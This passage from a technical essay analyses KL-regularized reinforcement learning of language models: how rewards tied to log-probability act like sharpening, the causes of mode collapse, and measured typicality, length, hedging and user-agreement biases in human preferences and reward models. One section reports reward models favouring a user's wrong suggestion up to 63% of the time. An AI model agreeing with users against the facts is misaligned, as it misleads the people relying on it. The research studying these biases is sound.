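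No temperature produces the last row, because any positive temperature keeps the answers in their original order. In that row, the second answer is the most likely and the fourth is more likely than the first. The fitted line for this reward has a slope of −0.44 and an R² of 0.15. Using that slope alone at β = 0.1 would give an exponent of −3.4 and put 89% of the probability on the fourth answer, which gets 25% in the last row.

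The slope correctly predicts the first change in entropy. Since a is negative, a weak tilt toward the two rewarded answers raises entropy slightly, to 1.29 nats at β = 3. A stronger tilt then lowers it to 0.56 nats.

For any reward of 0 or 1, the turning point has a simple formula. Let μ be the tilted model's chance of a correct response. Let δ be the average log-probability of correct responses under the reference model, minus that of incorrect ones. The tilt does not change the proportions within either group, so δ stays fixed, and the derivative becomes

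dH/dλ = −μ(1 − μ)(λ + δ)

If correct responses are more likely on average, entropy falls from the start as 1/β increases. If they are less likely, entropy rises until 1/β equals the size of the gap δ, then falls. In the example, δ is −0.33, so entropy peaks at β = 3. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the same quantity the self-reward gap and uses it to study when sharpening helps. Covariance is symmetric, so the sign of δ also determines how slight sharpening affects accuracy. If slightly sharpening a model would make it more accurate, slightly rewarding it for accuracy would make it less diverse.

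A 0/1 reward also limits the effect of lowering β. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, if a model is right 10% of the time, its optimum is right 90% of the time at a β of about 0.23. At β = 0.1, the optimum is already right 99.96% of the time. Lowering β further barely changes the optimum, whereas with a graded reward it keeps concentrating on higher scores.

### Two causes of collapse in the target

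*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the 2026 paper with nearly the same title, examines whether the objective even has a diverse solution. The paper uses the formula to calculate the exact odds between two responses, then tests the formula's predictions in small simulations. Each simulation starts with a model that is uniform over 100 possible tokens and trains it for 3,000 gradient steps on expected reward with a KL penalty.

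Their first result concerns responses that are equally likely under the reference model. With β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 gives odds of e¹⁰⁰ to 1 in favor of the higher-reward response. In the matching simulation, a low β made the model collapse onto the highest-reward token. A high β spread the probability over more of the good tokens but also left more on bad ones. The λ · Var(r) term predicts this pattern, because when log π_ref is constant, entropy can only fall as the tilt gets stronger.

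The second result is that responses with equal rewards have the same odds relative to each other at the optimum as under the reference model, whatever β is. In one simulation, one correct region was 15 times as likely as another under the reference model, and it was still 15 times as likely after training. If one correct answer is much more likely than others with the same reward, lowering β will never reduce the ratio between them.

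When rewards and reference probabilities both differ, β determines which response is more likely. In the toy case of GX-Chen and colleagues, two regions have rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and reference log-probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95. They should be equally likely when β is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The simulated model gave more probability to the region with the higher reference probability at β = 0.15 and to the one with the higher reward at β = 0.10. A line through the two regions' rewards, plotted against reference log-probability, has slope a ≈ −0.13, so γ = 1 + a/β reaches zero at the β where the order changes.

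This example also shows how narrow the useful range of β can be. By the formula, the odds between the two regions stay within 10 to 1 for any β above 0.06 but reach about ten billion to one at β = 0.01. A developer who lowered β to get rid of bad responses could easily lose one of the good ones too.

The paper's title covers two different kinds of collapse. Unequal rewards make the optimum narrower than the reference model, while equal rewards preserve any imbalance the reference model already had. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution multimodal if every high-reward response has a high probability, so a reference model that gives some of those responses low probability fails this standard before training begins. They propose changing the rewards to make all good answers equally likely, which adds diversity that the reference model lacked.

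Huang, Xu and Li (2026) apply similar reasoning to whole strategies in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. A strategy here is a group of solutions that training strengthens or weakens together. They prove that when the best strategy's reward exceeds the second-best's by enough relative to β, the optimum puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy. The same holds if the penalty uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL.

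The theorem gives each strategy a single fixed reward, which matters a great deal when rewards are 0 or 1. Suppose two strategies are equally likely under the reference model and succeed 90% and 60% of the time. If their rewards are those success rates, then at β = 0.01 the better strategy is favored by e³⁰, or about ten trillion to one. If the tilt instead applies to individual responses, it removes the failures and keeps the successes of both strategies, so the odds are only 90 to 60. The response-level calculation gives the true optimum of the standard objective. The strategy-level calculation could still describe training better if updates can't separate a strategy's successes from its failures.

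### Is reverse KL to blame?

A common explanation for lost diversity is the direction of the KL divergence. The reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ target), averages over the trained model's own responses, so it does not directly penalize the model for missing part of the target. The forward divergence, KL(target ‖ π), averages over the target's responses and heavily penalizes the model for making any of them very rare. Lambert's textbook describes reverse KL as tending toward "mode seeking" (settling on one peak of the target) and forward KL as tending toward "mode covering". *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that existing methods for training on verifiable rewards are prone to collapse because they minimize reverse KL.

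GX-Chen and colleagues reject this explanation. The standard picture comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated target. A single bell curve cannot match a target with two peaks, so it either covers one peak or spreads across both, depending on the direction of the divergence. But when they fitted a flexible distribution, with a separate probability for every option, both directions recovered both peaks, because either divergence is zero only when the fitted distribution equals the target. So when a model that can match the target ends up with one peak, they look for the cause in the target.

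Reversing the KL penalty also differs from reversing the divergence from the target. A penalty of KL(π_ref ‖ π) changes the target to the distribution given in the last section. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, for general rewards, the gradient of the resulting objective is not the gradient of a forward KL divergence toward any fixed distribution. Equally rewarded answers keep the same ratio under both penalties, which is 3 to 1 for the two rewarded answers in the four-answer example with β = 0.1. The main difference is that the wrong answers keep about 6% of the probability under the forward penalty, compared with less than 0.01% under the reverse penalty.

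*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports evidence on the other side. In its experiments, training with a reverse-KL objective produced a single style of solution, while training with a forward-KL objective produced several. The choice of penalty can therefore matter in practice, but because the two penalties have different targets, the result does not show that mode seeking caused the difference.

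GX-Chen and colleagues' argument assumes that the model can reach the target, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* examines what happens when it can't. In its toy example, a response has three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and is correct if the first and last tokens match. The trained model chooses each token by looking only at the one before, so it can't see the first token when it chooses the third. Nine of the 27 possible responses are correct, and the ideal distribution over them has an entropy of about 2.0 nats. At β = 0.1, the trained model put 97% of its probability on 000, and its entropy was 0.22 nats.

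Another model with the same restriction, fitted by forward KL, stayed much closer to the ideal distribution over correct responses, so the restriction alone did not force the collapse. But this more varied model was correct only 39% of the time, while the collapsed model was almost always correct. The direction of the divergence therefore does matter for a model that can't represent its target.

The restriction also does not fully explain the collapse. Gradient descent from the base model still collapsed at small β when the model could condition on both earlier tokens and so could represent the target exactly. Starting from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. Mode seeking cannot explain the collapse in this case, because a better solution was available and training did not reach it.

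### A test with tied rewards

Total entropy does not reliably show which of these causes is at work. Suppose a reference model is right half the time, and its correct responses have an entropy of 60 nats while its incorrect ones have 80. Removing every incorrect response lowers total entropy by 10.7 nats, even though the correct responses are as varied as before.

A cleaner comparison looks only at responses with the same reward. If T is a set of responses tied on reward, the factor exp(r/β) is the same for all of them and cancels:

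π*(y | x, y in T) = π_ref(y | x, y in T)

A pure tilt therefore preserves all of the reference model's diversity within T, at every β. This also holds for groups of responses, so if 30% of the reference model's correct solutions use algebra and 70% use geometry, the optimum's correct solutions have the same split. Researchers can run the test on ideas or methods without needing the probabilities of individual strings.

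If a trained model is narrower than its reference within such a set, something other than the tilt by that reward caused the narrowing. One possible cause is a typicality term in the training reward, which favors likely text even among responses of equal quality. *Verbalized Sampling* attributes mode collapse to such a bias in preference data. In the four-answer example, adding 0.1 · log π_ref to the reward at β = 0.1 gives γ = 2, and the two correct answers go from 75% and 25% to 90% and 10%.

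This makes it important to specify which reward is tied. If two responses get equal scores from the reward model used in training, those scores already include any typicality bias in the model, and the formula still predicts unchanged odds. Narrowing in that case points to imperfect optimization. To detect a typicality term, the responses must be tied on a separate measure, such as correctness or a careful human judgment of quality.

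The two explanations also predict different patterns. A typicality term stretches the log-odds between all tied responses by the same factor, γ, always in favor of the likelier one. Repeated runs should give the same result, and γ − 1 should double when β halves. Imperfect optimization could change the log-odds by uneven amounts, give different results from different random seeds, or reverse which of two responses is likelier.

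An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues is close to an ideal version of the test. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which was more likely under the starting model.

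The paper presents this result as a demonstration that standard training destroys diversity. The result does show that, but the collapse goes further than the paper's own formula predicts. The two answers have equal rewards, so the optimum keeps the starting model's odds between them. It does not turn a preference for 1 into a certainty, let alone produce a model that only gives 2. A program assigned the rewards, so they contained no typicality term, which leaves imperfect optimization as the explanation.

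Their toy simulations may show the same thing. With tied rewards, the optimum is practically identical at β = 0.01 and β = 0.001, because incorrect tokens already have negligible probability at β = 0.01. But the plot scales suggest that the tallest peak was around 0.2 at β = 0.01 and above 0.5 at β = 0.001.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a mechanism. They analyze gradient ascent on expected reward when a model chooses from a list of outcomes. If pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and Aᵢ is its reward minus the current average reward, the log-odds between two outcomes change at the rate

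d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢAᵢ − pⱼAⱼ

For two outcomes with the same above-average reward, this is positive whenever i is already more likely. In the four-answer example, the correct answers start with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and the average reward is 0.4. The log-odds between them initially grow at a rate of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 per unit of training time, even though both earn the same reward, because the first is sampled more often.

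With β above zero, the KL penalty pulls the odds back toward those of the reference model, and π* is the only stationary point at which every outcome keeps some probability. The drift toward collapse should therefore reverse if training lasts long enough. Sinha and colleagues go too far in concluding that collapse is unavoidable and that a KL penalty only opposes it, since their equation leaves the penalty out. With a β of 0.001, however, the pull is weak, and a model that has stopped producing one of the answers gets no more samples of it to learn from.

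For 0/1 rewards, the size of the KL divergence provides another check. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows that removing every incorrect response and changing nothing else gives a divergence from the reference model of −log p, where p is the reference model's chance of being correct. The optimum's divergence can never exceed this limit. For a prompt that the reference model gets right 10% of the time, the limit is 2.3 nats. If a trained model's divergence on such a prompt is 20 nats, at least 17.7 of those nats did not make it more accurate.

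## How closely human preferences and reward models follow log-probability

To predict a trained model's sharpening exponent, we need a value for the typicality weight a, which can only come from measurements on real preferences and reward models. Most of these measurements use likelihood per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. This difference changes the predicted exponent more than anything else in the calculation.

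### Human ratings

The most direct estimate comes from *Verbalized Sampling*. The paper starts from findings in psychology that people like familiar things more and judge easily processed text to be truer and better. It infers that annotators will favor typical text even when it is no more useful, and it writes the reward as

reward = usefulness + α · log π_ref(y | x) + noise

The noise depends only on the prompt. This is the earlier split into a log-probability part and a residual, with α in place of a.

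To estimate α, the paper uses HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each response separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. It takes 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and computes ℓ̄, each response's average log-likelihood per token under a large base model. It then fits a Bradley–Terry regression:

P(y₁ rated more helpful than y₂) = σ(α · [ℓ̄(y₁) − ℓ̄(y₂)])

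The estimate of α is 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. The effect is clearly positive but modest. When the difference in typicality is one standard deviation, the odds that raters favor the more typical response are 1.42 or 1.47 to 1, depending on the base model. If the differences are roughly normal, raters favor the more typical response in about 57% of pairs.

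The paper also fits a regression to all 28,283 pairs, with the difference in correctness as a second predictor. The coefficients fall to 0.46 and 0.49, but the odds ratios per standard deviation rise to 1.80 and 1.83 because likelihood varies more in the full set. The odds ratios imply that the standard deviation of the log-likelihood differences is about 0.6 nats per token in the matched pairs and 1.3 in the full set.

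Other preference datasets lack separate correctness ratings, so for these the paper counts how often a base model assigns the preferred response the higher likelihood. It tests five smaller base models on 2,500 pairs sampled from each of four datasets. The 20 agreement rates range from 51.6% to 61.7% and average 58%, compared with 50% for chance. The paper says the rates exceed chance by 4 to 12 points, but the two lowest exceed it by only 1.6 and 2.4 points, and the margin of error for samples of this size is about 2 points.

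These rates are weaker evidence of bias than the HelpSteer regression. Base models tend to give mistakes a lower probability, so agreement could exceed 50% even if annotators cared only about accuracy. One of the datasets, UltraFeedback, was labeled by GPT-4 rather than people. The paper does not specify whether this test compares total likelihoods or per-token averages.

### From tokens to whole responses

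*Verbalized Sampling* substitutes its reward into the formula for the optimum and gets γ = 1 + α/β. The log π_ref in that derivation is the log-probability of the whole response, but the regression estimated α from averages per token. If every response has L tokens, the average is the total divided by L, so the typicality weight and the exponent are

a = α/L

γ = 1 + α/(βL)

With α = 0.57, β = 0.1 and L = 200, the exponent γ is about 1.03, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.97. Leaving out L would give an exponent of 6.7 and a temperature of 0.15.

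| Response length | γ at β = 0.1 | γ at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 6.7 | 58 |
| 10 tokens | 1.57 | 6.7 |
| 50 tokens | 1.11 | 2.14 |
| 200 tokens | 1.03 | 1.29 |
| 1,000 tokens | 1.006 | 1.06 |

The raters' behavior shows why the correction is necessary. One standard deviation in the matched pairs is 0.62 nats per token, which amounts to a total difference of 123 nats between two 200-token responses. If α multiplied the total, the reward gap would be 70 and raters would favor the likelier response by about 10³⁰ to 1, whereas the odds estimated from the regression are 1.42 to 1.

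The paper does not make this conversion, which assumes that all responses have the same length and that α is the same at every length. The one-token row is therefore an extrapolation. The conversion also assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' slope without rescaling it, and that the reference model assigns the same log-probabilities as the base model in the regression, which is unlikely when the reference is a fine-tuned model. Relaxing these assumptions would change the numbers, but it would not justify leaving out L.

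*Verbalized Sampling* claims only that a positive α makes the exponent γ greater than 1, which remains true for responses of equal length. But it doesn't indicate how close to 1 γ might be. The derivation in the October 2025 version includes no length conversion, and the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, still gives typicality bias "a central role in mode collapse".

An exponent of 1.03 could still matter, because the loss of entropy also depends on how much log-probabilities vary. Suppose the reference model's 200-token responses to a prompt have a standard deviation of 20 nats. Under the normal approximation from the last section, the typicality term then reduces entropy by about 12 nats, or 0.06 per token. If the standard deviation is 87 nats, the loss is more than 200 nats, which may be all the entropy the responses have. The spread in HelpSteer's matched pairs would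 imply a standard deviation of 87 nats for single responses of this length. But the loss depends on the spread among one model's own responses to one prompt, which HelpSteer does not provide.

When response lengths vary, rewarding average log-probability per token is no longer equivalent to changing the temperature. Two responses that both average −1 nat per token get the same reward, but if one has 100 tokens and the other 200, their log-probabilities are −100 and −200. A reward equivalent to a temperature change would be linear in log-probability with a nonzero slope, so it would give these responses different rewards. In effect, a response of L tokens gets the exponent 1 + α/(βL), which is larger for shorter responses.

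### How length can reverse the sign

A preference for typical wording can favor responses that are less likely overall. Suppose response A has 100 tokens and averages −1.0 nats per token, while response B has 200 tokens and averages −0.9. With α = 0.57, raters slightly favor B, by odds of 1.06 to 1, even though its total log-probability is −180, compared with −100 for A. For this pair, the slope a of reward against total log-probability is therefore negative, and γ is slightly below 1.

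If raters also like longer answers for their own sake, the effect is stronger. Let the reward be α · ℓ̄ + δ · L, where δ is the value of each extra token. Suppose lengths average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 50, and ℓ̄ averages −1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, independently of length. The covariance of the reward with total log-probability is then

α · 200 · 0.1² − δ · 50² = 1.14 − 2500δ

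This turns negative once δ exceeds 0.00046, or 0.046 per 100 tokens. At that value, raters would choose an answer that is 100 tokens longer than an otherwise equal one only 51% of the time. A preference too weak for anyone to notice is therefore enough to turn sharpening into flattening.

The threshold depends heavily on the spread of ℓ̄. The matched HelpSteer pairs imply a standard deviation of 0.44 nats per token if the two responses in a pair vary independently. With that spread, raters would need to choose the longer answer about 70% of the time to reverse the sign.

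The choice between totals and averages can also reverse results in practice. *Score × Decoder* (2026) compares several ways of scoring a chat model's answers without knowing the correct ones. A likelihood score that favors short answers had a correlation of 0.49 with correctness across all questions, but only 0.15 after the easier questions were removed. Perplexity, which depends only on the average per token, had a correlation of −0.15 because the chat model wrote fluent wrong answers.

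How strongly people prefer longer responses varies among datasets. In the preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyzes, chosen responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%.

Reward models differ even in the direction of their length bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school math problems. Each problem had a short correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a correct answer padded to more than twice the length (about 477 words on average, compared with 171). The paper measured how often each model scored a correct answer above the incorrect one. An older model, built on the DeBERTa network, did little better than chance with short correct answers but usually chose correctly when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models did worse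 when the correct answer was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers and apparently overcorrected.

In the same paper, Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, penalized padding, but its rewards had a correlation of 0.27 with length across the responses in a general benchmark. Both can be true because some prompts call for longer answers and also tend to get higher scores, which creates a correlation across prompts. These differences between prompts don't affect the formula, which depends only on variation among responses to the same prompt.

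Fein and colleagues also measured the correlation between reward and length, using 64 responses to each prompt. It averaged 0.10 in absolute value across the five models on general requests, and 0.08 on math problems. If rewards for a prompt have a standard deviation of 1 and lengths have a standard deviation of 50 tokens, a correlation of +0.10 means 0.2 points of reward per 100 tokens. The thresholds in the example were 0.046 and 0.87, so a length bias of this size could reverse the sign of *a* or leave it unchanged, depending on how much typicality varies.

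### Reward scores and likelihood

Fein and colleagues also compared reward scores with likelihoods. They took 4,800 responses that 24 language models had written to real user requests and computed each response's likelihood per byte under ten instruction-tuned models. They then subtracted the median of the other models' figures from each model's figure. The difference measures how much more likely a text is under one model than under the others. They call the relation between this difference and reward "model-style reward sensitivity".

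The average absolute rank correlation with reward was between 0.08 and 0.12 for each of the five reward models. For some language models, the correlation was as strong as 0.2 to 0.4, either positive or negative. Squared, these correlations explain about 1% of the variance in reward ranks on average and 4% to 16% in the strongest cases.

These correlations do not give a value for a, because subtracting the median removes most of what makes text typical in general, which is what annotators are supposed to like, and dividing by bytes removes the effect of length. They are still evidence that a reward model can favor one model's style and penalize another's, so a typicality weight measured with one reference model may not apply to another. As with R², a low correlation does not rule out a strong effect on the trained model.

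*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) compares average reward across languages and finds that languages with less likely text usually get higher scores, which is the opposite direction to typicality bias. The rank correlation between reward and minus log-likelihood was positive in 14 of 16 combinations of reward model and dataset, with an average of 0.38. However, people usually want an answer in the language of their question, and raising all scores in that language by the same amount doesn't change the optimum. A reward model could therefore score less likely languages higher and still score the likelier of two answers higher within any given language.

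*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) avoids the problem of response length by comparing reward scores for individual tokens with log-probabilities from Google's Gemma models. "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate" rank near the top for the base models, but not for the instruction-tuned Gemma models or the reward models in the study. This suggests that reward models don't simply reproduce a base model's ranking, and that instruction-tuned models are closer to them in at least this respect. The comparison is qualitative, and the paper leaves a full analysis for future work.

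The paper also finds that words like "The" and "A" clutter the lists because they have high log-probabilities. These words are likely as the start of a longer response. When a reward model scores "The" as a complete answer, it is scoring a much less likely response, because the language model would also have to produce its end marker right after the word. Even for a one-word response, then, the log-probability of the next token can differ greatly from the log-probability of the response.

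*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) takes a more direct approach to open-ended questions, correlating average human ratings with reward scores and with negative perplexity. The correlation with perplexity would show whether people favor typical answers, but perplexity has the same length problem as the HelpSteer regression. Perplexity is also the exponential of the negative average log-likelihood. Responses that average −1, −2 and −4 nats per token have perplexities of about 2.7, 7.4 and 55, so a few unlikely responses can dominate a Pearson correlation.

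### Biases that belong to the residual

Some features of a response change its reward for reasons largely unrelated to its likelihood. In the formula, the residual reward u captures most of their effect.

For example, reward models penalize answers that express uncertainty. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. When only the correct answer had this opening, the reward models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models scored the confident one higher more often than not.

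The extra words also lower the response's log-probability, so in a regression, part of this penalty would look like a preference for likely text. But the penalty need not be proportional to the loss of log-probability, and it could be just as large when the reference model almost always hedges. If the reference model hedges 90% of the time and hedging lowers the reward by 0.5, the optimum at β = 0.1 hedges about 6% of the time. Lowering the temperature would instead make hedging more common.

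Reward models can also favor agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues chose questions that each reward model could answer correctly on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favored the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. This bias could coincide with likelihood if the reference model also tends to agree with users, but the reward scores alone can't establish whether it does.

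Reward models also respond to the order of options in multiple-choice questions, where results varied by 2 to 28 percentage points across positions A to D. Tone seems to matter too. *Preference learning in shades of gray* reports that chosen responses are slightly more joyful or loving and rejected ones slightly angrier.

Biases like these can reduce diversity even when the reward gives no weight to typicality. If a reward model scores cheerful answers 0.3 higher than neutral ones, then at β = 0.1 the KL-regularized optimum multiplies the odds of a cheerful answer over a neutral one by about 20.

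### Judges at different stages of training

Developers increasingly use language models to judge other models' writing, and those judgments can serve as rewards. If preference training teaches a model to write typical text, it might also teach the model to favor typical text when judging. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* on two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, which have public checkpoints from each stage of training.

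Nik Khah and Bahreini had each checkpoint in the OLMo-2 and Zephyr families write 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. They measured each story's predictability by its average surprise per token (negative log-likelihood) under the other family's base model. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average surprise by 9.2% for OLMo-2 and 24.9% for Zephyr. After DPO, the next stage, the reductions from the base model were slightly smaller, at 7.0% and 24.0%.

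By this measure, the writing became more predictable before preference training began. The typicality explanation does not easily account for this change, because ordinary fine-tuning uses no preference reward. DPO with a strong typicality weight should also have made the text still more predictable, but it did not. However, predictability was measured here with a base model from another family, while the formula concerns likelihood under the reference model.

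A second measure did keep changing at DPO. It is a story's surprise under the family's fully trained model minus its surprise under the family's base model, so a lower number means that training made the story less surprising. For OLMo-2, the average went from +0.43 nats per token for the base model's stories to −0.12 after fine-tuning and −0.57 after DPO. For Zephyr, the figures were +0.24, −0.14 and −0.33. A model's own samples have low surprise under that model, which widens the gap between the first and last stages. This does not affect the change from fine-tuning to DPO in OLMo-2, because its final model is a later checkpoint than the DPO model.

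To test the models' taste, Nik Khah and Bahreini had every checkpoint judge 200 pairs of stories written by the other model family. They asked which story was better, recorded the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token, and averaged over both display orders. They then regressed the probability of picking a story on the differences in surprise and log length. A negative slope on surprise means the judge picks the more predictable story more often.

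| Judge | OLMo-2 slope | Zephyr slope |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.057 | +0.024 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −0.048 | +0.023 |
| After DPO | −0.064 | +0.076 |
| Final, if different | −0.069 | – |

The changes are tiny and differ in direction between the two families. Near a 50% pick probability, a slope of −0.057 corresponds to about 0.23 in magnitude on the scale of the HelpSteer regression, less than half the human coefficient. Only the interval for the OLMo-2 base judge excludes zero.

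A moderate shift could have gone undetected with only ten prompts, so Nik Khah and Bahreini calculated 95% upper bounds on how far training could have moved a judge toward predictable stories. The largest bound is 2.7 percentage points for a pair with an average difference in surprise, and 5.5 points for a pair at the 95th percentile of difference. They warn that these bounds may be too low because they rest on so few prompts. The untrained OLMo-2 judge's preference for predictable stories was about 2.6 points on an average pair, so training could have roughly doubled it.

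Another weakness of the design is that the two stories in a pair always come from different training stages, so a judge that favors later-stage writing for its quality will also seem to favor predictable writing. When Nik Khah and Bahreini controlled for stage, using only the longer stories, the slopes for OLMo-2's DPO and final judges rose just above zero. They report that they did not detect the expected shift, and they make no claim about the direction of predictability's effect.

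Length had a larger effect. According to the fitted slopes, doubling a story's length lowered the final OLMo-2 judge's probability of picking it by about 11 points and raised the final Zephyr judge's by about 12. These effects were roughly twice as large as in the base judges. They are consistent with Fein and colleagues' finding that length bias can favor either longer or shorter texts.

The wording of the question mattered even more. When asked which text was "more creative", Zephyr's fine-tuned judge picked a copy of a story with its words in random order over the original 87% of the time. Scrambled text is extremely unlikely under any language model, so a reward based on this question would favor much less likely text in such cases. The base judges passed this check, and every judge passed when the question was which text was "better".

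None of this directly measures a reward model. A judge's answer comes from its next-token probabilities, whereas DPO trains how likely the model is to write each response. A preference in the training data could strongly affect what the model writes without changing how it judges.

### Correlation and cause

A reward that happens to rise with log π_ref has the same effect on the optimum as one that rises because of it. A researcher could measure the coefficient a by drawing many responses from the reference model for each prompt, scoring them with the actual reward model, and regressing the scores on total log-probability. The result would include the effects of length and style and show whether a is similar across prompts. None of the studies above reports this regression.

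The claim that annotators like typical text because it is typical requires more evidence. The HelpSteer regression holds correctness constant, but a correct response can still be badly organized, repetitive or off topic. A base model may assign such text lower probability, and raters have good reason to find it less helpful. The coefficient would then be positive even if raters had no bias toward typical text. Length could also distort the coefficient, because neither regression includes length as a predictor. Later tokens are often easier to predict than early ones, so longer responses may have higher average log-probability, and raters may like them for other reasons.

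Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to separate typicality from quality by making pairs of stories that differed only in predictability. Raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 made stories much less predictable, by 0.77 nats per token, but some stopped making sense. In one story, a map showed a river that had not existed for centuries, yet the river was described as missing from it. Some of the unusually unpredictable stories they chose from ordinary samples also had broken logic.

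The two researchers then rated eight pairs without knowing which story was which. They judged the more predictable story better in six pairs. But three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the eight more predictable stories. A regression on these pairs would show a preference for typical text, but much of that could be a preference for coherent stories. Eight pairs are too few to estimate anything, and four were deliberately extreme, but they show how the two preferences could be confused in a larger dataset.

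Intervening on the reward model gives stronger evidence about what causes its scores. Fein and colleagues found a direction in the reward models' activations that separates padded answers from short ones, and removed it. The average correlation between reward and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on general requests and from 0.08 to 0.01 on math problems, while accuracy on a standard benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. A similar intervention on typicality would help show how much of a reward depends on it, but the method worked poorly for agreement with the user, which was harder to separate from useful information.

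### Whether the verbalized prompt supports the explanation

*Verbalized Sampling* is named after a prompting method that recovers some of the lost diversity without further training. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke, and then samples from the answers.

The paper assumes that the trained model always gives its most likely response. When asked for one joke, the model therefore gives the same joke every time. When asked for five, it gives its most likely list, which can contain five different jokes. If the model also writes a probability for each joke, the list can represent a distribution in which some jokes are more common than others. The paper proves that such a list could reproduce the reference model's distribution exactly if the trained model wrote the right responses and probabilities, but it does not prove that the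 model will do so.

Some evidence suggests that models can come close to the frequencies in pretraining text. When asked directly for a US state, a model answered California 95% of the time and Texas most of the rest. But when Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for states with probabilities, the average over ten trials had a KL divergence of only 0.12 from the frequencies of state names in RedPajama, a public collection of pretraining text.

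For longer text, the probabilities can't be taken literally. The chance of writing any exact poem is far smaller than 10%, even if the model often writes poems with the same idea. At best, each number is the probability of a theme or joke, summed over all its possible wordings.

The method does increase diversity. The paper measures it by how different the responses' embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) are from one another, averaged over several models:

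| Task | One response at a time | A list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

But asking for a list without probabilities achieves 59% to 89% of the gain. Much of the benefit may come from the model having its earlier answers in context and not repeating them, which requires no information about the reference distribution. Human ratings of jokes showed a similar pattern. On a scale of 1 to 4, average diversity was 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities.

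The method's success is weak evidence for typicality bias, because the argument for the method holds whatever caused the collapse. A model that always tells one joke because of supervised fine-tuning, a small β or imperfect optimization would also give several jokes when asked for a list. The success does show that the trained model can still produce much of the variety that is missing when it is asked for one response.

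The paper's results by training stage point to more than one cause. It measured the diversity of poems written by the Tülu 3 models, which are built on Llama 3.1 70B. The base model scored 45.4. With single requests, the score fell to 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 after DPO, so about 70% of the loss came before training on preferences. Typicality bias in preference data could explain the remaining loss, but so could rewards that are unequal for other reasons. With the probability prompt, diversity stayed around 30 after both stages.

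Asking a model for responses with lower stated probabilities may not produce less typical text. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more varied responses when the prompt set a lower probability threshold. But when Nik Khah and Bahreini asked Zephyr's final model for a story with a probability under 10%, its stories were no less predictable to an outside model than usual. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that the model wrote melodrama, such as apocalypses and hidden rooms, which may well be predictable to a base model. The two tests differ in model size and in how many responses each prompt requested, and a set of stories can be varied even if each one is conventional.

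*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) offers another explanation for the gap between describing and sampling. When a prompt called for a uniform choice among several options, instruction-tuned models gave the same option more than 94% of the time. On some prompts, the options' log-probabilities differed by over 14 nats, or about a million to one. The paper concludes that instruction-focused post-training damages the model's ability to turn a described distribution into a random choice.

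One-token answers need no length correction, so the HelpSteer coefficient would have its largest effect on them. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7, which turns odds of 2 to 1 into about 100 to 1. For the gap to reach 14 nats, the reference model would already have to favor one option by about 8 to 1. A smaller β would lower that requirement, but even in this case, the most favorable for typicality bias, a gap that large needs either a reference model that strongly favors one option or a much weaker KL penalty.

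## Training experiments with log-probability rewards and task rewards

Researchers can deliberately create the special case by training a model with its own log-probability as the reward. The result depends on how close training gets to the optimum. In several experiments, getting closer made the model much worse.

### Log-likelihood as the reward

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, ask how a model could improve by scoring its own answers, since this adds no outside information. Their explanation is that a model can easily calculate the probability of any given response, but finding the most likely response is computationally intractable in the worst case. If likely responses also tend to be good, training can do some of that search in advance.

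The theory uses log π_ref as the reward, and the goal is a model that almost always gives the reference model's most likely response. The KL-regularized optimum, which is proportional to π_ref^(1 + 1/β), approaches this goal as β shrinks. Once that response has a probability above one half, picking the most likely token at each step will produce it, because each of its tokens must also have a probability above one half at its own step.

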